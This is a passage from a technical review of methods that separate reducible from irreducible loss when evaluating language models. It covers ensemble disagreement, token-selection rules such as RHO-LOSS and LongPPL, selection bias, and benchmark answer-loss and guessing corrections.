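4. Keep the lowest entropy among the candidates. A low value counts as a sign of ignorance.

The reasoning is that a fact stated in one document should also hold in the next, so a model that doesn't know the fact should copy it. One writer's arbitrary choice of words is much weaker evidence of what another writer will choose.

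An artificial experiment showed that a network can learn to behave this way. Researchers trained a model of about 100 million parameters on questions with two possible answers. The first digit of each question indicated whether its answer was fixed or changed at random every time. Without a hint, the model split its probability about evenly between the two answers for both kinds of question. A hint shifted probability toward the suggested answer, even a wrong one, when the question had a fixed answer, but had no effect when the answer was random.

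The results were much weaker on real text, which doesn't indicate which kind of question it contains. With labels from the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the test classified the 7-billion-parameter model's tokens with 67% accuracy, compared with 55% for the model's original entropy. Accuracy was 60% for the 30-billion-parameter model with labels from the 65-billion-parameter model. The test failed on Pythia models, with accuracies of 52% to 54%. In a separate comparison, removing the document marker lowered accuracy from 63% to 52%.

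These results may be weak because copying often makes sense even when the original word was arbitrary. If a long passage appears twice on the web, the second copy is probably a quotation or a duplicate page, so the next word will match too. In the coin example, this is like reading the first toss again instead of tossing the coin again.

### Disagreement among separately trained models

Another approach is to train several models on the same data with different random seeds. Their predictions should agree where the data determined the answer, and may differ where it didn't. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues worked out how much ignorance this disagreement can reveal.

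Suppose there are S models, the members of an ensemble. Pool their predictions by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities:

pooled q(y) = (1/Z) × exp[(1/S) Σ ln qₛ(y)],

where the sum runs over the members and Z makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

pool's loss = members' average loss + ln Z.

Z is never greater than 1, so the pool never does worse than the average member. The improvement, −ln Z, is called the spread. It is zero only if all members agree, and it can be calculated without knowing which token came next. Subtracting the irreducible loss E from both losses gives

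members' average loss − E = spread + (pool's loss − E).

The left side is the members' average reducible loss. The spread is the only part of it we can observe. The rest is the pool's remaining reducible loss, which includes every error the members share.

For example, two models might answer a yes-or-no question, with one assigning "yes" a probability of 90% and the other 10%. The square root of 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.3 for each answer, so Z is 0.6 and the pooled prediction is 50/50. The spread is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 nats. The table compares this pair with two models that both assign 50% to each answer. All losses are in nats.

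| Probabilities of "yes" | What decides the answer | Average loss | Irreducible | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | A fair coin | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | A fact | 1.204 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.693 |
| 50% and 50% | A fair coin | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | A fact | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

Disagreement between the models is therefore good evidence of ignorance. In the last row, both models lack the fact but the spread is still zero, so agreement is poor evidence of noise.

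In real ensembles of models trained with different seeds, most of the reducible loss was invisible. Corrected for the small number of members, the visible share ranged from about 5% for models with 7 million parameters to 15% for a pair with 6.9 billion. In the Delphi family, it rose from 9.3% at 447 million parameters to 14.4% at 9.7 billion. The share rises because invisible loss shrinks faster than disagreement as models grow. These figures assume the highest floor that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues considered. With the lowest floor, Delphi's share would rise only from 7.6% to 8.7%.

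A common alternative to the spread, known as BALD, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Researchers often treat this difference as the ignorance and the average entropy as the noise. If two models both assign 50/50 probabilities, this split counts the full 0.693 nats as noise even if the answer is a fact.

In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) applied this division to single tokens. They created variants of one model by randomly switching off parts of it, then adopted plain loss as a low-compute proxy for ignorance because it correlated with the variants' disagreement. But these variants share their whole training history. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that two runs that separate halfway through training show about 63% less spread than fully independent runs.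 Variants that never separate probably show even less.

Disagreement can still help identify the tokens where a model has most to learn. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used three signals to predict how far models were from a stronger reference model in each context: one model's entropy, the ensemble's spread, and a probe based on the one from Ahdritz and colleagues. The table gives R² for the largest models they tested in each family, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

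| Family | Entropy | Spread | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Qwen | 0.10 | 0.54 | −1.35 |
| Delphi | 0.12 | 0.35 | −1.59 |

Spread was the best signal in all four families, but entropy did better in the small character-level models. The probe scored poorly, possibly because it had only 1,152 contexts to learn from. The comparison also misses any ignorance the reference model shares with the ensemble, as it would with any reference model.

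### Predicting two answers instead of one

Johnson and colleagues collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict the first answer, then the second given the first. Seeing the first answer helps the model predict the second if it hasn't learned the true probabilities, but can't help if it has. They compare this to an exam, where only a student who doesn't know the answer gains by looking at someone else's.

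To check a trained model's answer y:

1. Record the probability p₁ that the model gives y as the first answer.
2. Insert y as if someone had given it, and record the probability p₂ that the second answer is also y.
3. Calculate the variance, p₁(p₂ − p₁), and the confidence, p₁/p₂.

To see why this works, suppose the model can't tell a group of coins apart. Let h be a coin's true chance of landing heads. The model's best prediction for one toss, p₁, is the average of h over the group. The chance that the same coin lands heads twice, p₁p₂, is the average of h². So p₁p₂ − p₁² is the variance of the true probabilities around the model's estimate.

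| Coins the model can't tell apart | p₁ | p₂ | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Half always land heads, half always tails | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the square root of the variance is 0.4, which is the distance from the model's 50% to the true 90% or 10%. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the variance equals the expected squared error of its probabilities. This holds even if the model is too small to learn the true pattern, a case in which ensembles tend to be overconfident.

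The test used photographs that more than 50 people had labeled, so the true label proportions were nearly known. The table gives squared errors, summed over the possible labels. The harder version of the test had scrambled pixels and extra labels.

| Method | Test | Predicted error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among 8 networks | Original | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Disagreement among 8 networks | Harder | 0.014 | 0.148 |
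| Best model trained on pairs | Original | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Best model trained on pairs | Harder | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its disagreement didn't change.

In another test, a 19-million-parameter language model learned to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement, such as the digit's name or whether it is even. The wording was therefore noise, although the digit itself was fixed. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, its answer "Sure, that's six" got a confidence of 0.25, and "That's an even number" got 0.53. The method thus detected that the model didn't know the digit, even though many answers would have been correct.

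However, calibration was imperfect. Some answers had a confidence above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers had values around 10,000.

The main obstacle is getting pairs of answers. Two people can each answer a set of test questions, but a corpus has only one continuation for most of its contexts. The two answers can also agree because both people know something that isn't in the prompt. Two reporters at the same race would both name Odile as the winner, so the method would classify a model's loss on her name as ignorance, even though that loss is irreducible given only the preceding words.

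### Digits that are determined but look random

Consider the text "48,271 × 90,437 = 4,365,484,427", with each digit as a separate token. The last digit is easy, because 1 × 7 = 7, and a rough estimate gives the first. The middle digits require many multiplications and carries. A model that can't multiply would give each possible value of a middle digit a probability of about 10%, for a loss of about ln 10, or 2.303 nats.

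The model would have the same loss on a digit in a randomly assigned serial number, where all of the loss is irreducible. All of the loss on the product's digits is reducible, so an evaluator who discarded them as noise would lose the tokens that could show a model learning to multiply. The table shows how each method would classify the two digits.

| Method | Middle digit of the product | Digit of a random serial number |
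|---|---|---|
| Reference model that can't multiply | Noise | Noise |
| Reference model that can multiply | Ignorance | Noise |
| Feeding a guess back | Ignorance if the model copies the guess, otherwise noise | Ignorance if the model copies the guess, otherwise noise |
| Ensemble whose members all guess evenly | Noise | Noise |
| Pairs of independent answers | Ignorance | Noise |

Only a reference model that can already multiply, or pairs of independent answers, would reliably get both digits right. The pairs work even if the model can't multiply, as long as it learns that two correct calculations give the same result.

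Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer a theory of why such tokens look random. They define randomness relative to an observer with limited time to compute. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within T steps, take the one that minimizes

length of the program + expected value of −log₂ P(data).

For that program, the second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable to an observer limited to T steps. The program's length, called epiplexity, measures the structure that the observer can extract.

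The clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string of bits. If it expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of ordinary entropy, because the seed determines the whole output. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly equal to its length for an observer limited to a feasible amount of computation, so almost every bit looks random to that observer.

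Multiplication is much easier than cracking a secure generator. A short program can multiply two numbers in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. So given the two factors and enough steps, the time-bounded entropy of the product is zero. A model that fails to predict a digit of the product may not have learned the procedure, or may be unable to carry out enough steps before it has to produce the digit. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the difference between a network's fixed number of layers and the longer calculations it can do by writing out its reasoning may matter here. The same model could then be unable to predict a digit when it must answer at once, but predict it easily after writing out its work.

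The order of the text matters too. If a text gives two large primes and then their product, the product is easy to compute. If it gives the product first, the product still determines the primes, but they are much harder to find.

Labeling a token as noise is therefore a claim about a particular predictor and the computation available to it, so the label may not hold for a stronger model. Fitted loss floors have the same weakness. If none of the models in a scaling ladder has begun to learn multiplication, their loss on the middle digits stays flat as they grow, and the fit counts that loss as irreducible. In arithmetic, we can catch this mistake by computing the digits with a calculator.

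## Restricting the loss to predictable tokens

Labels for single tokens are unreliable, but they may still be good enough to improve an average. If evaluators leave out most of the tokens that no model could predict, the rest dilute a real gain less. In an earlier example, a model acquired an ability that affects one token in 1,000, and its average loss fell by 0.0049 nats. Suppose a rule keeps only 2% of the text, including all the affected tokens. The average over the kept tokens then falls by

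0.0049 ÷ 0.02 = 0.245 nats.

Averaged over only the kept tokens, the drop in loss is 50 times as large. If those tokens vary about as much as the others, the sampling error grows only about sevenfold, the square root of 50. This works only if the rule keeps the right tokens. A poor rule can hide a new ability or make it look as if the model improved when it didn't.

### Fixing the set in advance

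To compare checkpoints on a restricted set of tokens, an evaluator should take four steps:

1. Choose the test text and a rule for which tokens count, including any reference model and cutoffs.
2. Apply the rule once and save the resulting set before looking at the checkpoints under comparison.
3. Score every checkpoint on that set, with the full text as context.
4. Report the loss on the kept tokens, the average over all tokens and the share of tokens kept.

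When we compare two checkpoints on a fixed set of tokens, the entropy cancels, as it does for the full average. If the set changes between checkpoints, the difference in loss also reflects how hard each set is.

The last step lets readers work out what happened to the tokens that the rule left out. If s is the share kept, then

full average = s × kept average + (1 − s) × excluded average.

Suppose a rule keeps 10% of tokens. Between two checkpoints, the average loss on those tokens falls from 0.50 to 0.45 nats, while the average over all tokens falls from 2.00 to 1.98. The kept tokens account for 0.005 nats of the 0.02 overall fall and the excluded tokens for 0.015, so the restricted loss excludes most of the improvement.

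### Excess loss against a reference model

Several selection rules come from work on training, where the aim is to avoid wasting computation. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, introduced a rule called RHO-LOSS. At each step, it takes a large random batch of examples and trains on those with the highest value of

loss of the current model − loss of a model trained only on held-out data.

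Ideally, the rule would pick the example that most reduces the loss on held-out data when the model trains on it. By Bayes' rule, this reduction can be computed without training on each candidate. It equals the example's loss under a model trained on the data so far, minus its loss under a model trained on both that data and the held-out data. To make this practical, Mindermann and colleagues replaced exact Bayesian updating with ordinary training and used a small second model trained only on the held-out data. In a test on handwritten digits, their ranking of examples had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking from the closest approximation to the ideal that they could compute.

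They call the small model's loss the "irreducible holdout loss", but it is one model's loss and not the entropy. The score is negative when the current model predicts an example better than the small model does. Still, when the researchers gave 10% of the examples random labels, RHO-LOSS tended to avoid the wrong labels, while choosing examples by high loss alone picked far more of them than random sampling did.

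*Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) carried the method over to language models. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, then applied the same subtraction to single tokens. They first continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and sorted about 320,000 test tokens by how their losses changed:

| Loss during training | Share of tokens | Interpretation by Lin and colleagues |
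|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% | Already learned |
| High, then low | 26% | Learned during this training |
| Low, then high | 12% | Unexpected |
| High throughout | 11% | Probably noise |

As with any loss that stays high, the last group could also include tokens that require an ability the model never acquired.

"Rho-1: Not All Tokens Are What You Need" used a reference model trained on carefully chosen mathematical text to calculate each token's excess loss. In the main experiment, the smaller model trained only on the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the top 70%. The smaller model averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine math and science tests, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. The larger model averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8% after ordinary training.

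Much of this gain may come from the reference model's training data rather than from avoiding noise. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model. The best version of that method raised average accuracy on six of the tests by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 22.6 points when the reference model was trained on the carefully chosen text. High excess loss therefore partly identifies tokens that resemble the reference model's training data, so an evaluator who chooses a reference model also chooses which abilities to measure.

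Excess loss needs a fixed set of tokens to work as a metric. During training, the algorithm picks new tokens for every batch, and should drop a token once the model has learned it. A metric that reselected tokens this way would always measure the largest remaining gaps, and might hardly fall even as the model improved. The evaluator should choose the fixed set using the reference model and perhaps an early checkpoint that isn't part of the comparison. Subtracting the reference model's loss then makes no difference to comparisons, because it is the same for every checkpoint.

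The computation a reference model requires matters less in evaluation than in training, because the model has to read the test text only once. For training, Lin and colleagues cite *No Train No Gain* (2023) as finding that selecting examples batch by batch doesn't save computation overall.

Lin and colleagues have some evidence that a restricted loss tracks ability. Across five checkpoints, accuracy on two math tests rose as the loss on selected tokens fell. But they had trained the model on this kind of token, and the loss on the unselected tokens rose significantly, which an evaluator who saw only the loss on selected tokens would have missed.

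### Tokens that depend on distant text

A narrower rule can target a particular ability, such as using information from many pages earlier. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggests that perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss in nats per token, may reflect only how well a model uses nearby text.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, proposed LongPPL, which is perplexity over a restricted set of tokens. A reference model reads each token twice, once with the full context and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens. The rule keeps the token if

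ln p(full context) − ln p(short context) > 2, and

ln p(full context) > −2,

where p is the reference model's probability for the actual token. The first condition means that the distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second means that the reference model gives it a probability above 13.5%.

They checked the rule on a retrieval test where they knew which tokens contained the answer. The first condition alone separated answer tokens from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and the two conditions together reached 98.2%. They then calculated LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports. The table gives its correlation with scores on three long-document benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, so a useful measure should have a correlation close to −1.

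| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| All tokens, weighted by their gain from distant text | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Both the predictability condition and the separate reference model were essential. Without the condition, the correlation almost disappeared. When each model chose its own tokens, seven of the nine scored between 1.64 and 1.68, because each was scored on tokens it already predicted well. With a shared reference model, the scores ranged from 1.99 to 3.47.

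With only nine models, a correlation of −0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.98 to −0.59 by the standard formula, which assumes the models are independent. The models also use different tokenizers, which affects perplexity per token and may partly explain why ordinary perplexity performed poorly.

The choice of reference model can also change how similar models rank. Mistral-7B had a better (lower) LongPPL than Qwen2-7B when Qwen2-72B was the reference, 2.48 against 2.66, but a worse one when Mistral Large 2 was the reference, 3.10 against 2.48. To compare models with different tokenizers, Fang and colleagues turn the kept tokens back into text and score each model on its own tokens that fall within that text.

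The cutoff matters because small benefits from distant text are common. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. In the government reports that Fang and colleagues used, fewer than 10% of tokens passed the first condition. With so few tokens kept, short documents can give erratic results. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes documents with fewer than ten kept tokens because LongPPL on those documents sometimes jumped to extremely large values.

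A token-selection rule designed to measure one ability may do worse than the average loss over all tokens when used to measure another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares measures for ranking styles of written-out reasoning. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62. The reasoning was short, so there was little distant text for LongPPL to use.

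Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, provide the best example of a fixed set in use. They wanted to know how much models gain from extra training on long documents. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the tokens once, and the researchers scored every model on the same set. They fitted

ln(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B₁/D₁^β₁ + B₂/D₂^β₂ + C,

where N is the number of parameters, D₁ the amount of ordinary training data and D₂ the amount of long-document data. They had 109 combinations of size and data. A fit to the four smaller model sizes predicted the results for the largest with an average error below 2%.

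The fitted C was negative, although ln(LongPPL) is an average loss and can't fall below zero. Qiao and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a description of the range they tested. Restricting the loss made it predictable but didn't solve the problem of estimating a floor.

They also averaged the parameters of the four most recent checkpoints before scoring, which removed much of the fluctuation. In addition, they calculated ShortPPL, which covers tokens that the reference model predicted reasonably well, but no better with the distant text. If LongPPL and ShortPPL improve equally, the model may just be getting better at language in general. Scores on RULER also rose overall during the longest run, which suggests that the improvement in LongPPL reflected a useful ability.

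### Rules that depend on the actual token

LongPPL's second condition can reward overconfidence. It uses the probability of the token that actually came next, so it keeps likely outcomes and drops unlikely ones from the same kind of context. For example, suppose a rule keeps only outcomes to which a reference model gave a probability above 50%. With the earlier coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the rule keeps only the heads if the reference model's probabilities are correct.

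| Model's probability of heads | Loss on all tosses (nats) | Loss on kept tosses (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 70% (correct) | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.105 |

The overconfident model scores worst of the three across all tosses but best on the kept ones. LongPPL's lower cutoff reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A safer rule uses the entropy of the reference model's prediction, which doesn't depend on which token came next. For a coin flip, it would keep both heads and tails or neither. Lin and colleagues tried entropy as a selection rule for training, with the reference model trained on the same web pages. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 when they used the reference model's loss.

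### Asking whether the right token ranks near the top

Another way to limit the influence of noise is to score the correct token's rank instead of its exact probability. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines RBPₖ as the share of tokens that the model ranks among its k most probable candidates. A surprising name may add 7 nats to the total loss, but it counts as a single miss in RBPₖ.

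They measured RBPₖ for 24 models from four families on four datasets, and found that

−ln RBPₖ ≈ c × S^(−α),

where S is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, and c is a constant. The formula fitted well for k from 1 to 100. It broke down when k was 20,000 or 30,000, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, perhaps because nearly every token then counted as a success and a few odd ones dominated the result.

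The formula has no constant for irreducible error, so it implies that a large enough model would always rank the right token first, which is impossible for ordinary text. Even a perfect predictor of the biased coin is right only 70% of the time, so −ln RBP₁ can't fall below 0.357. Leaving out this limit probably makes the fitted exponent too low, as it does for scaling laws of loss. The problem should be smaller for larger k, because the actual token is more often among the 100 best candidates than in first place. This may partly explain why the exponent was close to 0.2 for k = 100 but below 0.1 for k = 1.

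Ranking also discards information. Models that assign heads a probability of 51%, 70% or 90% all have an RBP₁ of 0.7. If a model raises the probability of a correct digit from 1% to 20% but another digit still ranks higher, RBP₁ doesn't change. Rank-based scoring is therefore a useful addition to a restricted loss, but a poor way to detect the early stages of learning.

### How selection turns noise into a gain

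The most serious mistake is to choose the tokens that improved most and then report how much they improved. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good, and the change in each token's loss is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the average gain among the top fraction f of tokens is

0.3 × φ(z) ÷ f,

where z is the cutoff that a fraction f of a standard normal distribution exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. For the top tenth, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the average gain is 0.53 nats. The chosen tokens seem to have become about 1.7 times as probable, although the model has learned nothing.

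A larger test set doesn't help. With a million independent tokens, the top tenth contains 100,000, and the apparent gain has a standard error of only 0.0004 nats, so the usual error bars would make a false result look precise.

The remedy is to select tokens on one set of runs and score them on another. New runs of the same two stages of training, with different random seeds, have new noise, so on average the false gain disappears and a real gain remains. The table compares the example above with a case that has the same noise but in which 1% of tokens truly improve by 1 nat.

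| | Average over all tokens | Top tenth, same runs | Same tokens, new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real gain | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 1% of tokens improve by 1 nat | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

The two cases look almost alike on the original runs, but on the new runs the real gain is clear and about ten times as large as in the full average. Selecting tokens is therefore useful if the scoring is independent.

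Scoring a later checkpoint of the same run isn't enough. If both original checkpoints contribute equally to the noise, about half of the false gain comes from tokens whose loss happened to be low at the second one. A third checkpoint with independent noise and the same ability would then seem 0.26 nats worse, which an evaluator could mistake for forgetting.

A rule can be good for training and still have this flaw as a metric. *ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) chooses training tokens partly by how far their loss has fallen since an earlier version of the model. Combined with a score based on attention, this rule beat fine-tuning on all tokens by up to 4.3%. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method creates selection bias, but note that this can improve the trained model. An evaluator who used the *ssToken* rule to report progress would make the mistake in the example.

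Developers rarely train their largest models twice. They can instead select tokens with smaller models or with models from another developer. They can also use a rule that depends only on the text, like the one in *Zoology*, which identified word pairs that had already appeared in the same document. Evaluators can apply such a rule to new text as a further check.

The same caution applies to cutoffs. Fang and colleagues tried four combinations of cutoffs for LongPPL, and the correlations with the three benchmarks ranged from −0.75 to −0.96. They took their default cutoffs from earlier experiments without tuning them. Reporting only the best combination would have been another form of selection.

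### Abilities that the reference model lacks

Independent runs don't help if the rule excludes the important tokens. In the multiplication example, a reference model that can't multiply gives the correct middle digit a log-probability of about −2.30, which is below LongPPL's cutoff of −2. A rule with that cutoff would drop the digit, so a new model could learn to multiply without changing the restricted loss.

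This failure matters most for the strongest models, since they are the most likely to have abilities that the reference model lacks. Three precautions can help:

- Always keep tokens whose answers can be checked in another way, such as digits that a calculator can produce.
- Track the loss on the excluded tokens, and examine those that improve in several independent runs.
- When a stronger reference model becomes available, make a new set and score the old checkpoints on it too.

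A fixed set of tokens can also become too easy. Once a model gives nearly every token in the set a probability of about 95%, the loss is about 0.05 nats, and no later model can lower it by more than that. Lin and colleagues' selection kept changing during training, which avoids this problem but makes checkpoints hard to compare. Evaluators could add a harder set before the old one becomes too easy, and score several checkpoints on both. Comparing their losses on the two sets would show whether a slowdown comes from the model or from the test.

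### Noise that stays in the context

When evaluators exclude a token's loss, they should keep the token in the text, because the model uses it as context for every later prediction. In the sentence about the winner, the name "Odile" is almost impossible to predict the first time, but a model needs to read it there to predict it when it appears again.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated a token's two roles in training, as a target to predict and as context for later tokens. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a corpus, either with random tokens or with plausible ones chosen by a language model. They used the replacements only as targets, only as context, or as both, and measured how much each kind of corruption raised the loss on clean text.

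When the replactokens served as both targets and context, random and plausible ones did similar damage. Plausible tokens did less damage than random ones when they served only as targets, and more when they served only as context. In the experiments with two newer model families, the gap was 0.06 to 0.09 nats for targets and 0.04 to 0.07 nats for context. The order was the same across model sizes and amounts of training data.

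Yuan and colleagues also tested whether ignoring the loss at corrupted positions would help. They knew exactly which tokens they had replaced with plausible ones, but leaving out the loss on those tokens repaired none of the damage. Marking the same tokens as unreliable in the model's input repaired about 40% of it.

These experiments concern training, but corrupted context can also distort a metric. Yuan and colleagues had a model write 32 tokens in the middle of a human text, always choosing its most probable next token, and then let the original text resume. The generated tokens had an average loss of only 1.2 nats, but they raised the loss on the next human token by 9.6 nats, compared with 6.4 for random tokens in the same place.

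Machine-written passages like these are easy to predict, so a rule that selects predictable tokens would tend to keep them. It might also keep the human text that follows, where a high loss could come from the disrupted context rather than a lack of ability. Excluding single tokens can't solve this, so evaluators need to remove such passages before applying the rule.

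## Scoring tasks that have known answers

Benchmark questions come with answer keys, so evaluators don't have to work out which tokens test an ability, as they do with running text. The most common way to restrict the loss is to give the model the question followed by the correct answer and count only the loss on the answer. The model still reads the question, but the unpredictable names and phrases in it don't add to the loss.

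Suppose a checkpoint gives "Paris" a probability of 1/32 as the capital of France. The answer loss is 5 bits on a five-byte word, or 1 bit per byte. A later checkpoint gives "Paris" a probability of 1/4, which lowers the loss to 0.4 bits per byte. If both checkpoints give "London" a higher probability than "Paris", both get the question wrong, and the improvement doesn't show up in accuracy.

### Signal and noise in benchmark scores

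Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much this change of metric helps developers who use small models to make decisions about large ones. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, across models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation ÷ average, across the last few checkpoints of one model.

If a group of models averages 40% on a test and the best beats the worst by 8 points, the signal is 8/40, or 0.20. If one model's last checkpoints also average 40%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the noise is 2/40, or 0.05, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 4. Measuring noise this way needs no extra training. To check the method, the researchers trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying the initial weights or the data order. Benchmarks with more noise between runs also tended to have more noise between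 late checkpoints (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order).

The full study covered 30 benchmarks and hundreds of models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. One experiment used models trained on 25 corpora to test whether small models' scores ranked each pair of corpora in the same order as the scores of models with a billion parameters. The rankings agreed more often on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio (a correlation of 0.79), but neither signal nor noise alone predicted agreement well. Another experiment used models of up to a billion parameters to forecast the score of a 13-billion-parameter model.

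The researchers then replaced each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy, with bits per byte on the correct answer. The table gives the results before and after this change. "Right order" is the share of corpus pairs that 150-million-parameter models ranked correctly.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Right order | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
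| Minerva MATH (competition math) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89% → 92% | 4.3% → 0.4% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82% → 83% | 3.5% → 18.6% |

Decisions based on the small models improved on 90% of the benchmarks, and forecast errors fell on 73%. The gains were largest in math and programming, where small models rarely produce a correct answer but can still assign one a higher or lower probability. The forecasts got much worse on SQuAD and Jeopardy.

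The study defines a correct decision using the same metric for both the small and the large models. A good result therefore shows that answer loss in small models predicts answer loss in larger ones, but not that it predicts which large model will answer more questions correctly. A metric can also have a high signal-to-noise ratio without measuring the intended ability. For example, a test of how well models predict semicolons might separate them very consistently.

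### More than one right answer

Answer loss still has an irreducible part when a correct answer can take several forms. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and a model writes "12" half the time and "twelve" the other half. If the answer key has "12", the model's loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, even though it is always right. Longer answers, such as worked solutions and programs, can vary more. Comparing two checkpoints cancels this part only if both divide their probability among the correct forms in the same way. Fine-tuning that changes a model's style can therefore change its answer loss without changing its ability.

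Majumdar makes a similar distinction for code. Many programs can satisfy the same specification, so the exact text is unpredictable even when the specification fully determines whether a program is correct. Running the program against tests removes this source of noise, so programming benchmarks usually report the share of programs that pass.

Some questions have no single correct answer in any form. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as

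R* = 1 − H(Y | X) ÷ H(Y),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the desired output and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once the model has the prompt. R* is 1 for arithmetic and formal proofs. Missing facts and differences in taste both lower it, and a fuller prompt can make up only for the missing facts.

R* is a share of information, not a maximum test score. Suppose experts split 70 to 30 on every question of a yes-or-no test, and the majority favors "yes" on half of the questions. H(Y) is 1 bit and H(Y | X) is 0.881 bits, so R* is 0.12. Yet if the answer key records the opinion of one randomly chosen expert per question, the highest expected score is 70%, which a model gets by always giving the majority's answer.

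Majumdar looked for such ceilings in public benchmark results. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models were nearly tied at scores well below the maximum. When they were nearly tied on math benchmarks with exact checking, their scores were close to perfect. This fits the theory, but inconsistent grading or a weakness that all current models share could also produce a tie at a low score.

### Correcting for guessing

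Guessing raises accuracy above zero even for a model that knows nothing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and picks at random among k choices on the rest. Its expected score is s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives

corrected score = (score − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k).

A score of 40% with four choices becomes 20%, as does a score of 60% with two choices. The correction makes tests with different numbers of choices easier to compare, but it doesn't remove the randomness of guessing. With four choices, it increases the sampling error by a third, along with the differences between scores. It also assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the choices. A model that can always rule out two of the four choices scores 50%, which the formula corrects to 33%, even though the model doesn't know any answer for certain.

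Random guessing isn't always the right baseline, either. Many benchmarks select the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and features such as length or common words can make the correct answer more probable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured the baseline by averaging the scores of ten very small models. It was 21.5% on ARC-Challenge and 30.4% on SciQ, both science tests. With the usual 25% baseline, the formula would estimate that these models know 7% of the answers on SciQ.

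### The ceiling from wrong labels

A simple formula shows how much wrong answer keys lower a model's score. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, and a the share that the model truly answers correctly. If key errors are unrelated to difficulty and the model's mistakes spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong choices, then

expected score = (1 − e) × a + e × (1 − a)/(k − 1).

The last term covers the rare cases where the model makes the same mistake as the key. For a perfect model, a is 1, so the ceiling is 1 − e. The table uses the 6.49% error rate that *Jais 3* cites for MMLU, which has four choices per question.

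| True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 90% | 84.4% |
| 95% | 88.9% |
| 98.3% | 92.0% |
| 100% | 93.5% |

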